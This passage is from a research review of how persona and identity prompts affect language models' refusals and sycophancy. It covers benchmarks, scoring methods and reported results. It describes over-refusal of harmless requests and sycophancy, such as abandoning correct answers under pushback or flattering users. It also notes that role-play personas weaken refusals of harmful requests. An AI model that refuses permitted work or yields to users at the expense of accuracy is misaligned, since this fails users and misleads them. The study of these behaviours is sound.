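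The second experiment casts doubt on both effects, since they shrank to about half a point or less in most cases, and the direction reversed for the selfish Llama and Qwen models. Three things changed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

The conditions also differed in more than the partner's name. The instruction to be selfish or public-spirited came at the start of the prompt when the partner was unnamed, but after the partner's name when there was one. The prompts that gave only the rules avoid this problem, and in the first experiment they produced the smallest effects for three of the four models. In the second experiment, the model played "against" an unnamed "opponent" but "with" a named partner, which suggests a contest in one case and a joint activity in the other.

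The prompts named the partner but didn't tell the model its own name, so it is also doubtful that the models identified the partner as themselves. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when tested through the API, could easily be led to misidentify itself. Claude Sonnet 4 once treated the name "Claude Sonnet 4" in the prompt as a sign that it was playing "another AI". Some of the effect could therefore come from a model's associations with the named system, or simply from the presence of a name.

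An experiment could separate these possibilities by stating both identities. GPT-4o would be told that it is either GPT-4o or Claude, and separately that its partner is either GPT-4o or Claude, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. If recognising a copy matters, contributions should differ when the two names match, whichever name it is. If the model simply expects GPT-4o to be a cooperative partner, it should contribute more to GPT-4o under either identity. A further condition could pair the model with another AI system on the same invented team, since an arbitrary group label had a larger effect than a real difference in architecture in the conformity experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

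## Measuring refusal under different identities

A refusal test counts refusals, which left gaps in the data in the economic games. It can show whether a chatbot given a new identity still declines harmful requests, and whether it has started refusing ordinary questions.

### Two sets of requests and two rates

A test with only harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The researcher also needs harmless requests, preferably ones that look harmful at first glance. The test then measures the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it refuses, which is called the over-refusal rate. In this invented example, each identity receives 100 requests of each kind.

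| Identity | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 80 points |
| B | 95 | 25 | 70 points |

On the harmful requests alone, B looks safer. But B separates the two kinds of request less well than A does. Statisticians call the difference between the rates Youden's J:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

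A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a $J$ of 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often has a $J$ of 0. The formula treats answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one as equally bad, which won't suit every product. Switching from A to B means refusing 5 more harmful requests and 15 more harmless ones. If both kinds are equally common, B is better only if answering one harmful request is worse than refusing three harmless ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful, answering one harmful request has to be worse than refusing 297 harmless ones.

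*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless requests in one test and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

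Recent commercial models differ just as much in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models requests for help with protein design, each in three versions that differed in how dangerous the target protein was. A separate set of 15 requests had an openly harmful aim. The table shows the percentage of requests that some of the models refused.

| Model | Harmless target | Dangerous target, research purpose | Openly harmful aim |
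|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |

Opus 4.7 would rank second of the 19 by overall refusals. Its $J$ on the first two columns is 0.23, down from 0.67 for Opus 4.6, because it refused far more harmless requests and had no room to improve on the dangerous ones. Gemini's $J$ is 0.13 if the middle column counts as harmful and 0.92 if the last one does. The last column has only 15 requests, but some requests in the middle column may well deserve an answer, and Weidener and colleagues had no expert judgement of which ones.

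### The main sets of requests

Most studies of identity and refusal borrow their requests from a few public collections.

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 handwritten safe requests of ten types, and 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 machine-written requests that only seem toxic, and a smaller toxic set |
| PHTest | 3,260 machine-written requests that only seem harmful |
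| FalseReject | Harmless requests that tend to cause over-refusal |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests, used to test whether a model declines them |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests about violence, crime, misinformation and privacy, among other topics |
| JailbreakBench | Attempts to get round a model's safety training |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Requests flagged as potentially unsafe |

A typical safe request from XSTest is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Many models now answer such requests. In Al Hasan and Biswas's test, Qwen2.5-72B refused none of the safe requests, so giving it an identity could not have improved its score.

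The choice of test set can also change which model appears to refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B refused more of them than Teuken-7B in OR-Bench (11.1% versus 4.6%) but fewer in XSTest (4.2% versus 11.1%). The XSTest figures are probably too low, because they seem to have been divided by all 450 requests instead of the 250 safe ones. Correcting this would give 7.6% for Llama-3-8B and 20% for Teuken-7B. Researchers should therefore test an identity on more than one set before describing it as cautious.

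### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to score replies is to search them for phrases such as "I cannot". In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase on their list. Some of their prompts asked whether a certain person would classify a text in a certain way, and because the list includes "no", an ordinary answer of "no" could count as a refusal. Bose's software, by contrast, missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

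Phrase matching works well on blunt refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared it with a panel of three model judges on a sample of 150, and the two methods agreed 97% of the time. In all four disagreements, phrase matching missed a hedged refusal. This error is more likely in identity experiments than in most others, because a persona changes how a model words things. A model playing a pirate may decline in slang without saying "I cannot", so it would seem to refuse less often than the baseline.

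Model judges can assess a reply by its meaning, but they disagree about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Across the tested models, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their unsafe-answer rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found 0.11% of answers unsafe and the other 1.12%. One of the researchers checked 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly sided with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. These counts add up to more than 50, which is impossible if the researcher and both judges chose from the same labels, so it is unclear what the check measured.

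A judge can also fail. In a follow-up experiment by Weidener and colleagues, one judge labelled 58% of the replies it was given as non-responsive, but the researchers found that these included long technical answers.

Human raters are the best check on a model judge, but they are slow, so studies use them on small samples. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), one researcher rated 50 replies to XSTest and agreed with the model judge on 98% of them. Having people rate a sample of replies from each identity would show whether the judge is equally accurate for all of them.

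Scorers need separate categories for replies that mean different things. These invented replies answer a request to rate a text's offensiveness as a Muslim person would.

| Kind of reply | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't help with that." | Refusal |
| Partial answer | "Parts of it are rude, but I won't give a number." | A category of its own |
| Refusing the persona | "I'm an AI, so I can't answer as a Muslim person." | Identity not adopted |
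| Lacking information | "I'd need to know who wrote this." | No answer, but not a refusal |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe similar distinctions, but their phrase matching groups all these replies together. A model that rejects the persona then looks over-cautious about the task, though it might have rated the text if the prompt had not mentioned a Muslim person.

Counting partial answers as refusals can change a refusal rate considerably. Across all the models in *RefusalBench*, direct and indirect refusals made up 30% of replies, or 47% with partial answers and the few unusable replies included. The models' ranking by refusal rate hardly changed, but two identities of one model could easily differ in how often they give partial answers.

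A graded scale keeps some of this information. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has GPT-5-mini score responses from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (shutting down the conversation), with partial refusal at 2. A plain refusal scores 3, one that cites policy scores 4, and one that scolds the user can score 5. The user gets no help in any of these last three cases, so a stern persona could raise the average by tone alone. Scoring tone separately would be better for comparing identities.

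### Fifteen personas and three harmless tasks

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured over-refusal on tasks that give a model little reason to refuse. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how polite a text is, or rate how offensive it is. The researchers gave them 15 personas covering gender, race, religion and disability, such as a woman, a Black person, an atheist and a physically disabled person. They combined three wordings with three answer formats to make nine versions of each prompt. The first format let the model answer freely, the second told it to give only a label, and the third also told it that it had to pick one of the options.

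Fifteen personas and nine prompts make 135 combinations for every text, which is too many to run on 16 models. The researchers instead used a Monte Carlo design, in which each text got ten randomly chosen combinations, balanced so that every persona and prompt appeared about equally often. This cut the logic task from 405,000 requests per model to 30,000.

Over-refusal averaged 1.37% on logical inference, 5.64% on politeness and 14.68% on offensiveness. Two Llama 2 models from 2023, with rates of 77% and 87%, account for much of the offensiveness average. Without them it is 5.1%, and the median of all 16 models is about 2%. The newest models, such as Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3.2-3B, refused almost no requests, but refusals of offensiveness requests rose between Gemma versions, from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13% for Gemma2-9B.

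Refusal rates differed greatly between personas. These were the five personas that models refused most and the five they refused least, averaged over models and tasks.

| Refused most | % | Refused least | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black person | 14.7 | Christian person | 5.6 |
| White person | 12.3 | Woman | 4.5 |
| Transgender woman | 8.4 | Atheist person | 4.5 |
| Muslim person | 8.3 | Man | 4.3 |
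| Transgender man | 8.3 | Able-bodied person | 4.2 |

The paper attributes the pattern to biases against vulnerable groups, but the White persona's second place doesn't fit that well. The published prompts for the logic task ask how a Black person would classify something, rather than telling the model "You are a Black person", so a model that refuses may be avoiding a stereotype. Identity words alone may also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B, with no persona assigned, refused to respond to a harmless message from someone who was proud to be Jewish.

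Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas increase over-refusal, but that earlier work overestimated this effect. In their statistical analysis, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and then the persona, and prompt wording mattered least. The table below shows offensiveness results for five models and helps reconcile these conclusions. The rates without a persona are derived from the differences the study reports.

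| Model | No persona | With a persona | With a persona, free format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.0% | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0% | 13.2% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Comparing the first two columns shows how adding a persona changes a model's refusals. For Gemma2-9B, it accounts for practically every refusal. The ranking of causes doesn't measure this effect, because all the prompts behind it had a persona. It only compares the 15 personas with each other. The ranking also depends on which models were in the sample. Their refusal rates range from 0% to 87%, so the choice of model is bound to explain most of the variation, even though adding a persona has a large effect on Gemma2-9B.

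The low rank of the prompt is also misleading. Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B refused about half the time or somewhat less when they could write freely, and almost never when they had to give a label. Each format made up about a third of the prompts, so the free format accounts for nearly all of these two models' refusals. Llama2-13B refused less in the free format than in the others, and such opposite effects partly cancel when an analysis pools the models. A researcher who demands a bare label may therefore conclude that a persona has no effect on refusal when the format has suppressed that effect.

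### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

Role-play can weaken refusals, so models also need to be tested on harmful requests while in character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, eight fictional characters, such as the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, cut each one off at ten different points, and added an XSTest request to the end of each shortened copy. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others consisted of everyday tasks such as planning a trip.

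At the start of the conversations, the characters answered more unsafe requests and refused more safe ones than the same models without a persona, and both lowered their $J$. As the conversations went on, they refused more unsafe requests and came to resemble the baseline. They also refused more safe requests, but only in the interviews.

The researchers attribute the change to the model gradually reverting to its default behaviour. Their analysis of wording supports this, since 41% fewer word patterns distinguished characters from the baseline by the last round. Reversion explains the change on unsafe requests well, but not why characters in interviews became more likely to refuse safe ones.

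The design makes the early results hard to interpret. The persona prompt told the model to stay in character and never reveal that it was an AI, which rules out a common way of refusing. Some of the effect may therefore come from that instruction rather than the character. The judge also counted any reply without an explicit refusal as an answer. When asked how to "snipe" a politician, the model playing Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. This counted as answering an unsafe request, though it helps nobody do harm. HAL's description includes the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," which may make refusals more likely.

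### A persona meant to make a model safer

A persona can also raise refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B that it was a "meticulous safety monitor" and described the role in about 150 tokens. This raised its refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. The single sentence "You are a safety monitor" raised the rate by about half as much.

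The researchers used 79 requests, so the improvement amounts to 14 more refusals. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is roughly 3 to 33 percentage points. The model also refused 53.2% of requests with an empty system prompt, and 55.7% with Qwen's usual system prompt, which calls it a helpful assistant. The average across all twelve personas in the study was also 53.2%, so merely having an identity doesn't seem to cause the improvement.

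The persona had a smaller effect on some other models. Expert prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 19% to 29% and left Mistral-7B's at 68%. Two models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs never refused, with or without the persona. Each model normally judged its own replies, so the rates can't be compared across models.

Hu and colleagues sent no harmless requests in their refusal tests, so their result could describe identity B in the first example. The full description tells the model to avoid "unnecessary refusals for benign requests", but nobody measured whether the model followed this instruction. Nor can one assume which way a system prompt will change over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio, compared system prompts that stressed helpfulness with ones that stressed scrutiny. The scrutiny prompts increased over-refusal in some models,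 but in others they had little effect or reduced it for certain topics.

The description also includes an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so this is another persona that spells out the behavior being tested. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants more refusals, but a researcher should test the instruction without the character.

### The model's identity and the user's role

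The distinction between describing the model and describing the user matters especially for refusals, because a user's occupation is evidence about why they are asking. A change in refusals may therefore reflect a judgement about the request. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the user's role by removing the stated role from harmful and harmless requests and checking whether the model switches between refusing and complying.

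Weidener and colleagues varied how the prompt described the model and the user, testing five models on 36 of their protein-design requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of the requests with the original prompt, which called the model a research assistant. It refused 83.3% when the prompt called it a senior researcher, and 87.2% when the prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. A rise of under seven points on 36 requests could easily be chance, though vouching for the user might be expected to lower refusals. The senior researcher prompt also mentioned judgement about misuse, so it changed more than the model's occupation.

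The refusal rates of the two Claude models tested varied by no more than 6.7 points under any system prompt. Those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 27 to 87 points, mainly because one prompt told the models to refuse when in doubt. Anthropic's interface returned most of the Claude refusals as filtered content instead of written replies. If a filter outside the model makes the decision, an identity statement may have little effect on it, and a stable refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model itself responds to the identity, so researchers should count filtered replies separately.

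### When refusals remove answers from other tests

Refusals also distort tests of other things, because they rarely remove answers at random. Suppose a model rates 100 texts for offensiveness, giving 50 mild ones a 2 and 50 harsh ones a 4, for an average of 3.0. With a persona, it refuses to rate 40 of the harsh texts but rates the rest exactly as before. The average of the remaining 60 ratings is 2.3, so the persona appears to make the model rate texts as less offensive.

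Comparing the identities only on the 60 texts that both rated gives the right answer here, a difference of zero, but it can't show how the persona would have rated the other 40. To see how much those missing ratings could matter, the researcher can replace them all with the lowest possible rating and then with the highest. On a five-point scale, the persona's average could then be between 1.8 and 3.4, so the data do not show that it differs from the baseline.

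Bose's minimal-group experiment has the same weakness, because the personas reduced refusals and the favouritism scores therefore came from different sets of trials. Scoring a refusal as a good answer also distorts comparisons. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) puts refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale, and the Claude models' low scores partly reflect how often they refused. An identity that made a model refuse more would look less harmful on this scale even if the model's other answers were no safer.

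## Measuring sycophancy under different identities

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A model playing a warm companion might do this more than one playing a blunt critic. Testing this is complicated because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and an identity statement could change one without affecting the others.

### Four behaviours and their scores

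The table gives an invented pair of prompts for each of four behaviours. Each prompt starts a new conversation, except the second prompt in the first row, which follows the model's answer in the same conversation.

| Behaviour | First prompt | Second prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney." | Share of correct first answers that the model abandons |
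| Echoing an opinion | "I think cities should ban cars. Do you agree?" | "I think cities should not ban cars. Do you agree?" | Share of pairs in which the model agrees with both users |
| Praising weak work | "Rate this poem from 1 to 10." | "I wrote this poem and I'm proud of it. Rate it from 1 to 10." | Rise in the rating, for example 2 points if it goes from 5 to 7 |
| Excessive validation in personal advice | "I got angry when my flatmate left me to clean up after her party. Was I in the wrong?" | "I left my flatmate to clean up after my party, and she got angry. Was I in the wrong?" | Share of conflicts in which the model clears both people |

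A model may agree with a user because it would have given that answer anyway, so a single prompt isn't enough to measure sycophancy. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models from 2024 about 353 opinions in six languages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 63 of the opinions in English and 160 in Arabic. The language clearly affected how often it agreed, but neither number measures sycophancy on its own, because the researchers didn't also present the opposite opinions. The prompt also attributed each opinion to "one of my friends", so a model that disagreed with the opinion wasn't disagreeing with the user.

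Perez and colleagues began this line of research in 2022 with questions, written by language models, that test whether answers follow the user's stated views. They found that some models matched the user's views in more than 90% of cases, as cited by Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues added several tests in which they stated a preference, challenged the model's answer or put a wrong answer in the question, then checked whether the model moved towards agreement (described in *Sweet Talkers*, 2026).

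Most later work has stuck to factual questions. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered models contradicting a correct answer to side with a user's error, while only 12 covered open praise. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Giving up a correct answer after pushback got the highest rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language 0.21. The experts disagreed a great deal, although 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem. A report that an identity "increases sycophancy" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the behaviour.

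### The tests in use

SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) tests the first behaviour with questions on mathematics and medicine. *FIGS* (2026) describes SycEval's four cumulative levels of pushback: the user contradicts the answer, then adds a claim of expertise, then a justification, and finally a made-up source. A model judge marks the answers before and after the pushback. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a simpler version on multiple-choice questions, in which the only pushback is "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

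*ELEPHANT* (2025) covers personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's desired self-image too much. Much of its material comes from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, whose members read a poster's account of a conflict and vote on whether the poster was at fault. A judge checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's description of the situation without question. A separate score counts how often the model clears the poster. On posts where the forum had blamed the poster, eight models did so 42% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 65%.

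SYCON-Bench, another 2025 test, applies pressure over several turns of conversation. Later tests distinguish more carefully between proper and improper agreement. *FIGS* gives separate scores for yielding to pressure without new evidence and for correcting an answer after a valid challenge. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, introduced SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages in which every user claim is labeled for validity. A model fails only if it endorses, or doesn't challenge, a claim that called for correction. Their automated grader agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 replies.

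### Counting changed answers

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, and the user then disputes every answer. The model drops 30 of its 150 correct answers (20%) and corrects 25 of its 50 wrong ones (50%). SycEval calls the first kind of change regressive and the second progressive, and its overall rate adds them together. The overall rate in this example is 55 out of 200, or 27.5%, even though nearly half of the changes were improvements. According to *PARROT* (2025), the overall rate in the original SycEval study was about 58%, and most of the changes were from wrong to right.

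Suppose a deferential identity raises the two rates to 40% and 70%. Both rise by 20 points, so the model yields more in general, but the gap between its responses to sound and false objections is unchanged. A researcher who reported only the first rate would call this identity sycophantic, and one who reported only the second would call it open-minded. The model finishes with 125 correct answers instead of 145, because it started with more correct answers than wrong ones. An identity that lowered the first rate to 10% and left the second at 50% would improve the model's judgement.

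The identity can also change which questions the model initially answers correctly. A model playing a careless character gets fewer questions right at first, and those are probably the easier ones. Comparing two identities is therefore safer on questions the model initially answered correctly under both.

Some answers would have changed without any pushback. The researcher can count these by repeating the experiment with a neutral request to answer again instead of the objection. If 12 of the 150 correct answers change in this rerun, pushback accounts for roughly 18 of the 30 losses, or 12% of the correct answers instead of 20%. Some characters, such as the persona with schizophrenia in PERSIST, give less stable answers than others, so every identity needs its own rerun to avoid mistaking instability for sycophancy.

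The form and timing of the objection should also stay the same across identities. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) creates plausible objections by finding questions that models answered differently and basing the objection on one of the conflicting answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence from SycEval that models agree more often when the user's view appears in the original question than when it follows the model's answer. *Sweet Talkers* cites Kim and Khashabi's 2025 finding that models yield more readily to conversational feedback than to the same kind of disagreement presented as an evaluation task.

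### Tests that rank models differently

Two of the main tests rank the same models in opposite orders. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. They suggest that developers now train models to withstand factual pushback but have incentives to favour warmth in emotional conversations. Another set of tests, Syco-bench, measures how much models take sides, mirror the user, favour work because of who made it, and accept delusions. *PARROT* reports that the correlations between Syco-bench's tests were below 0.3. If a model's score on one test is such a weak predictor of its score on another, there is no good reason to assume that giving it an identity will change both.

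*How Valid Are Existing Measures of AI Sycophancy?*, a 2026 review by Peters and Piedrahita of 113 studies, raises doubts about much of this work. According to a summary by Klem and Peters, definitions of sycophancy varied widely, and researchers seldom checked whether a model would give the same answer twice, the problem that the neutral rerun addresses. Also, 96% of the studies tested models mainly through an API, although most people use a website or an app.

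To measure how much this last choice matters, Klem and Peters gave ELEPHANT prompts to four models through both the website and the interface, and collected 57,000 replies. Averaged over four kinds of social sycophancy, ChatGPT-5.3 scored 82% on its website and 64% through the interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and 45%, and Gemini 3 Flash 57% and 47%. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower on the website, with 61% there and 68% through the interface.

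The gap may come from the companies' hidden instructions, which often include a statement of identity, like the one Lehr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT. But websites also differ in their settings, safety filters and model versions, and Klem and Peters couldn't separate these causes. Where a company's instructions are known, a researcher could send them through the programming interface and see how much of the gap remains.

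The biggest difference was in moral sycophancy, which DeepSeek showed in 82% of conflicts through the interface and 43% on the website. The model is given one person's account of a conflict and, in a fresh conversation, the other's, and it fails if it clears both people. The test needs no judge, but it shares a weakness with questionnaires. A model that always answers "not the asshole" fails every time without favouring the person telling the story. A lenient persona would therefore score worse than a harsh one even if neither persona's verdicts depended on who was asking. Counting the conflicts in which the model blames both people would reveal such a habit, as would telling the story in the third person.

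### How the neutral question decides the result

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, shows how much measured sycophancy depends on the baseline. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal choices without a right answer, such as what to call a cat, and had them reply with only "yes" or "no". The questions about each choice were worded neutrally, with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and with a tentative tag ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Every model answered them for both options, so a preference for one option cancels out. The table shows how often, on average, the models said yes to three wordings.

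| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agreed more with the tentative user than with the confident one in all three wordings, and nearly every model showed this pattern. Compared with the neutral question, however, "right?" lowered agreement by anywhere from 1 to 17 points, depending on the wording. In the first wording, "right?" tended to make older models agree slightly more and newer ones agree less. The effect went from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from +4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the older models' agreement came from a general tendency to answer "yes", since it shrank when letters replaced "yes" and "no".

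New models still tend to agree with users who want approval. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models, when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as "right?" does. The newer models seem to react to the form of the request. Parikh warns that if developers trained them on requests like those in a test with a fixed tag, the test will make them look as if they are no longer sycophantic when they still are.

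Parikh used no personas, but the baseline problem should apply to them too. When a wording raised a model's neutral rate by 10 points, it raised agreement with "right?" by only about 6. If a cheerful persona worked the same way, it might raise the neutral rate from 50% to 70% and the rate with "right?" from 45% to 57%. The tag's effect would go from −5 to −13 points, so the persona would appear to make the model less sycophantic even though the model agreed more often in both cases. Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" under each identity avoids the neutral question.

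### Giving the model a personality

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how the Big Five traits affect sycophancy. They set each trait high, medium or low with the adjective prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues. After the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user rejected the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers each model changed.

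| Persona | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 79.2 | 91.7 | 62.5 | 40.5 |
| Low agreeableness | 1.6 | 6.4 | 58.1 | 23.9 | 13.2 |
| Medium agreeableness | 1.2 | 37.6 | 73.5 | 31.6 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 16.0 | 92.8 | 91.5 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Low conscientiousness | 98.8 | 87.1 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 80.7 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.3 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 52.7 | 31.5 |

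Compared with no persona, high agreeableness had no consistent effect on how often models gave way. The rate rose in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, fell in Llama 4 Maverick and hardly changed in the other two. Compared with the medium persona, high agreeableness raised the rate in all five models, by 14 to 55 points. The medium persona made every model stand by its answers more often than it did with no persona. Perhaps any emphatic description of a character has this effect, or perhaps being told to be neither trusting nor distrustful makes a model less accommodating. Either way, the comparison with the medium persona is the better test of agreeableness because both prompts describe a character at similar length. Han and colleagues got a different result, with an agreeable identity that barely affected how often models gave way.

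Low conscientiousness had the largest effect, raising GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate from 9.5% to 98.8%. But the description begins "I'm extremely unsure" and goes on to "irresponsible" and "careless". Someone who is extremely unsure will back down when challenged, so this is another persona that nearly describes the behavior being tested. Fitz and colleagues varied the tone, the order of the adjectives and the temperature, and the average rates were still 76% for low conscientiousness and 29% for high. Those checks show that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing, but they don't separate carelessness from self-doubt. Removing "unsure" from the description would help to separate them.

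The score also combines correct and incorrect first answers. GPT-4.1 initially got about 20% of the questions wrong, both without a persona and with the agreeable one. If the percentages in the table cover all questions, every answer it changed in those two conditions could have been wrong to begin with, so the rise from 9.5% to 16.0% may not include any lost correct answers. But with the low-conscientiousness persona, the model initially got 64.0% right and kept at most 1.2% of all its answers, so it must have given up at least 98% of the correct ones. The score may also include apologies without a changed answer, since the results label it "admits mistakes".

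The table gives GPT-4.1's percentage of correct answers on the study's other tests, which help show how the personas affected the model. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and ETHICS tests everyday moral judgements. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, but the figures here cover only its biology questions. The last persona combines low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism.

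| Persona | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ETHICS | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 83.2 | 71.4 | 86.0 |
| Low conscientiousness | 67.8 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 70.4 |
| High conscientiousness | 84.5 | 83.2 | 72.1 | 85.2 |
| Low agreeableness | 83.8 | 80.5 | 41.3 | 84.6 |
| High agreeableness | 84.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 85.2 |
| Combined "dark" persona | 84.1 | 80.9 | 45.0 | 85.2 |

With low conscientiousness, GPT-4.1 did worse on everything, as one would expect from a careless character. Fitz and colleagues count the drop on WMDP as a loss in safety, but a model that knows less about weapons would normally count as safer. The combined persona is more informative because it changed 81.9% of its answers after pushback while its MMLU score stayed within a point of the baseline, so poor performance in general can't explain why it gave in. Low agreeableness alone made GPT-4.1 stand firm but also made its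 moral judgements much worse, which is a good reason not to treat a low sycophancy score as evidence of good character.

The paper claims that low conscientiousness reduces models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points, but in its results for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, scores fell much less on most of these tests. It also suggests that sycophancy might explain why extraverted personas score lower on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this explanation, because it changed about 17% of its answers as an extreme introvert and 18% as an extreme extravert, yet its TruthfulQA score rose with the introverted persona and fell with the extraverted one.

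### Describing the user instead

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) lists persona prompts as one of five ways to measure sycophancy. This category includes both "I am" prompts, which give the user a persona, and "You are" prompts, which change the model's identity.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of the user's identity on 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had written each SycoDrift message for a particular fictional user. Before the message, the model saw a one-paragraph profile of that user, a profile of a different user, or nothing. The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while the mismatched one changed it very little. The increase with the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

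The mismatched profile is a good control because it rules out the possibility that any profile, matched or not, makes a model more agreeable. It doesn't show why the match matters. The model may be flattering a user it has information about, or the profile may make the claim more believable. If a user says that their business plan is sound and the profile lists twenty years of experience in that trade, some extra agreement is reasonable. The validity labels were fixed before the profile was added, so the grader may count such agreement as a failure.

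The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 3.9 points instead of 7.0 when a long conversation about science and programming separated it from the message. Without any profile, a long conversation with a fictional user also raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the message was written for a different user. Length didn't cause this increase, because the science conversation alone lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points.

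The user's demographic details may also affect sycophancy. Klem and Peters cite *Intersectional Sycophancy*, a 2026 study by Maltbie and Raval, which found particularly high sycophancy towards Hispanic users. An experiment on the model's own identity should therefore keep the description of the user fixed or leave it out. Otherwise, a model told it is a nurse talking to a frightened patient may become more agreeable because of the patient.

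### Training a model to be warm

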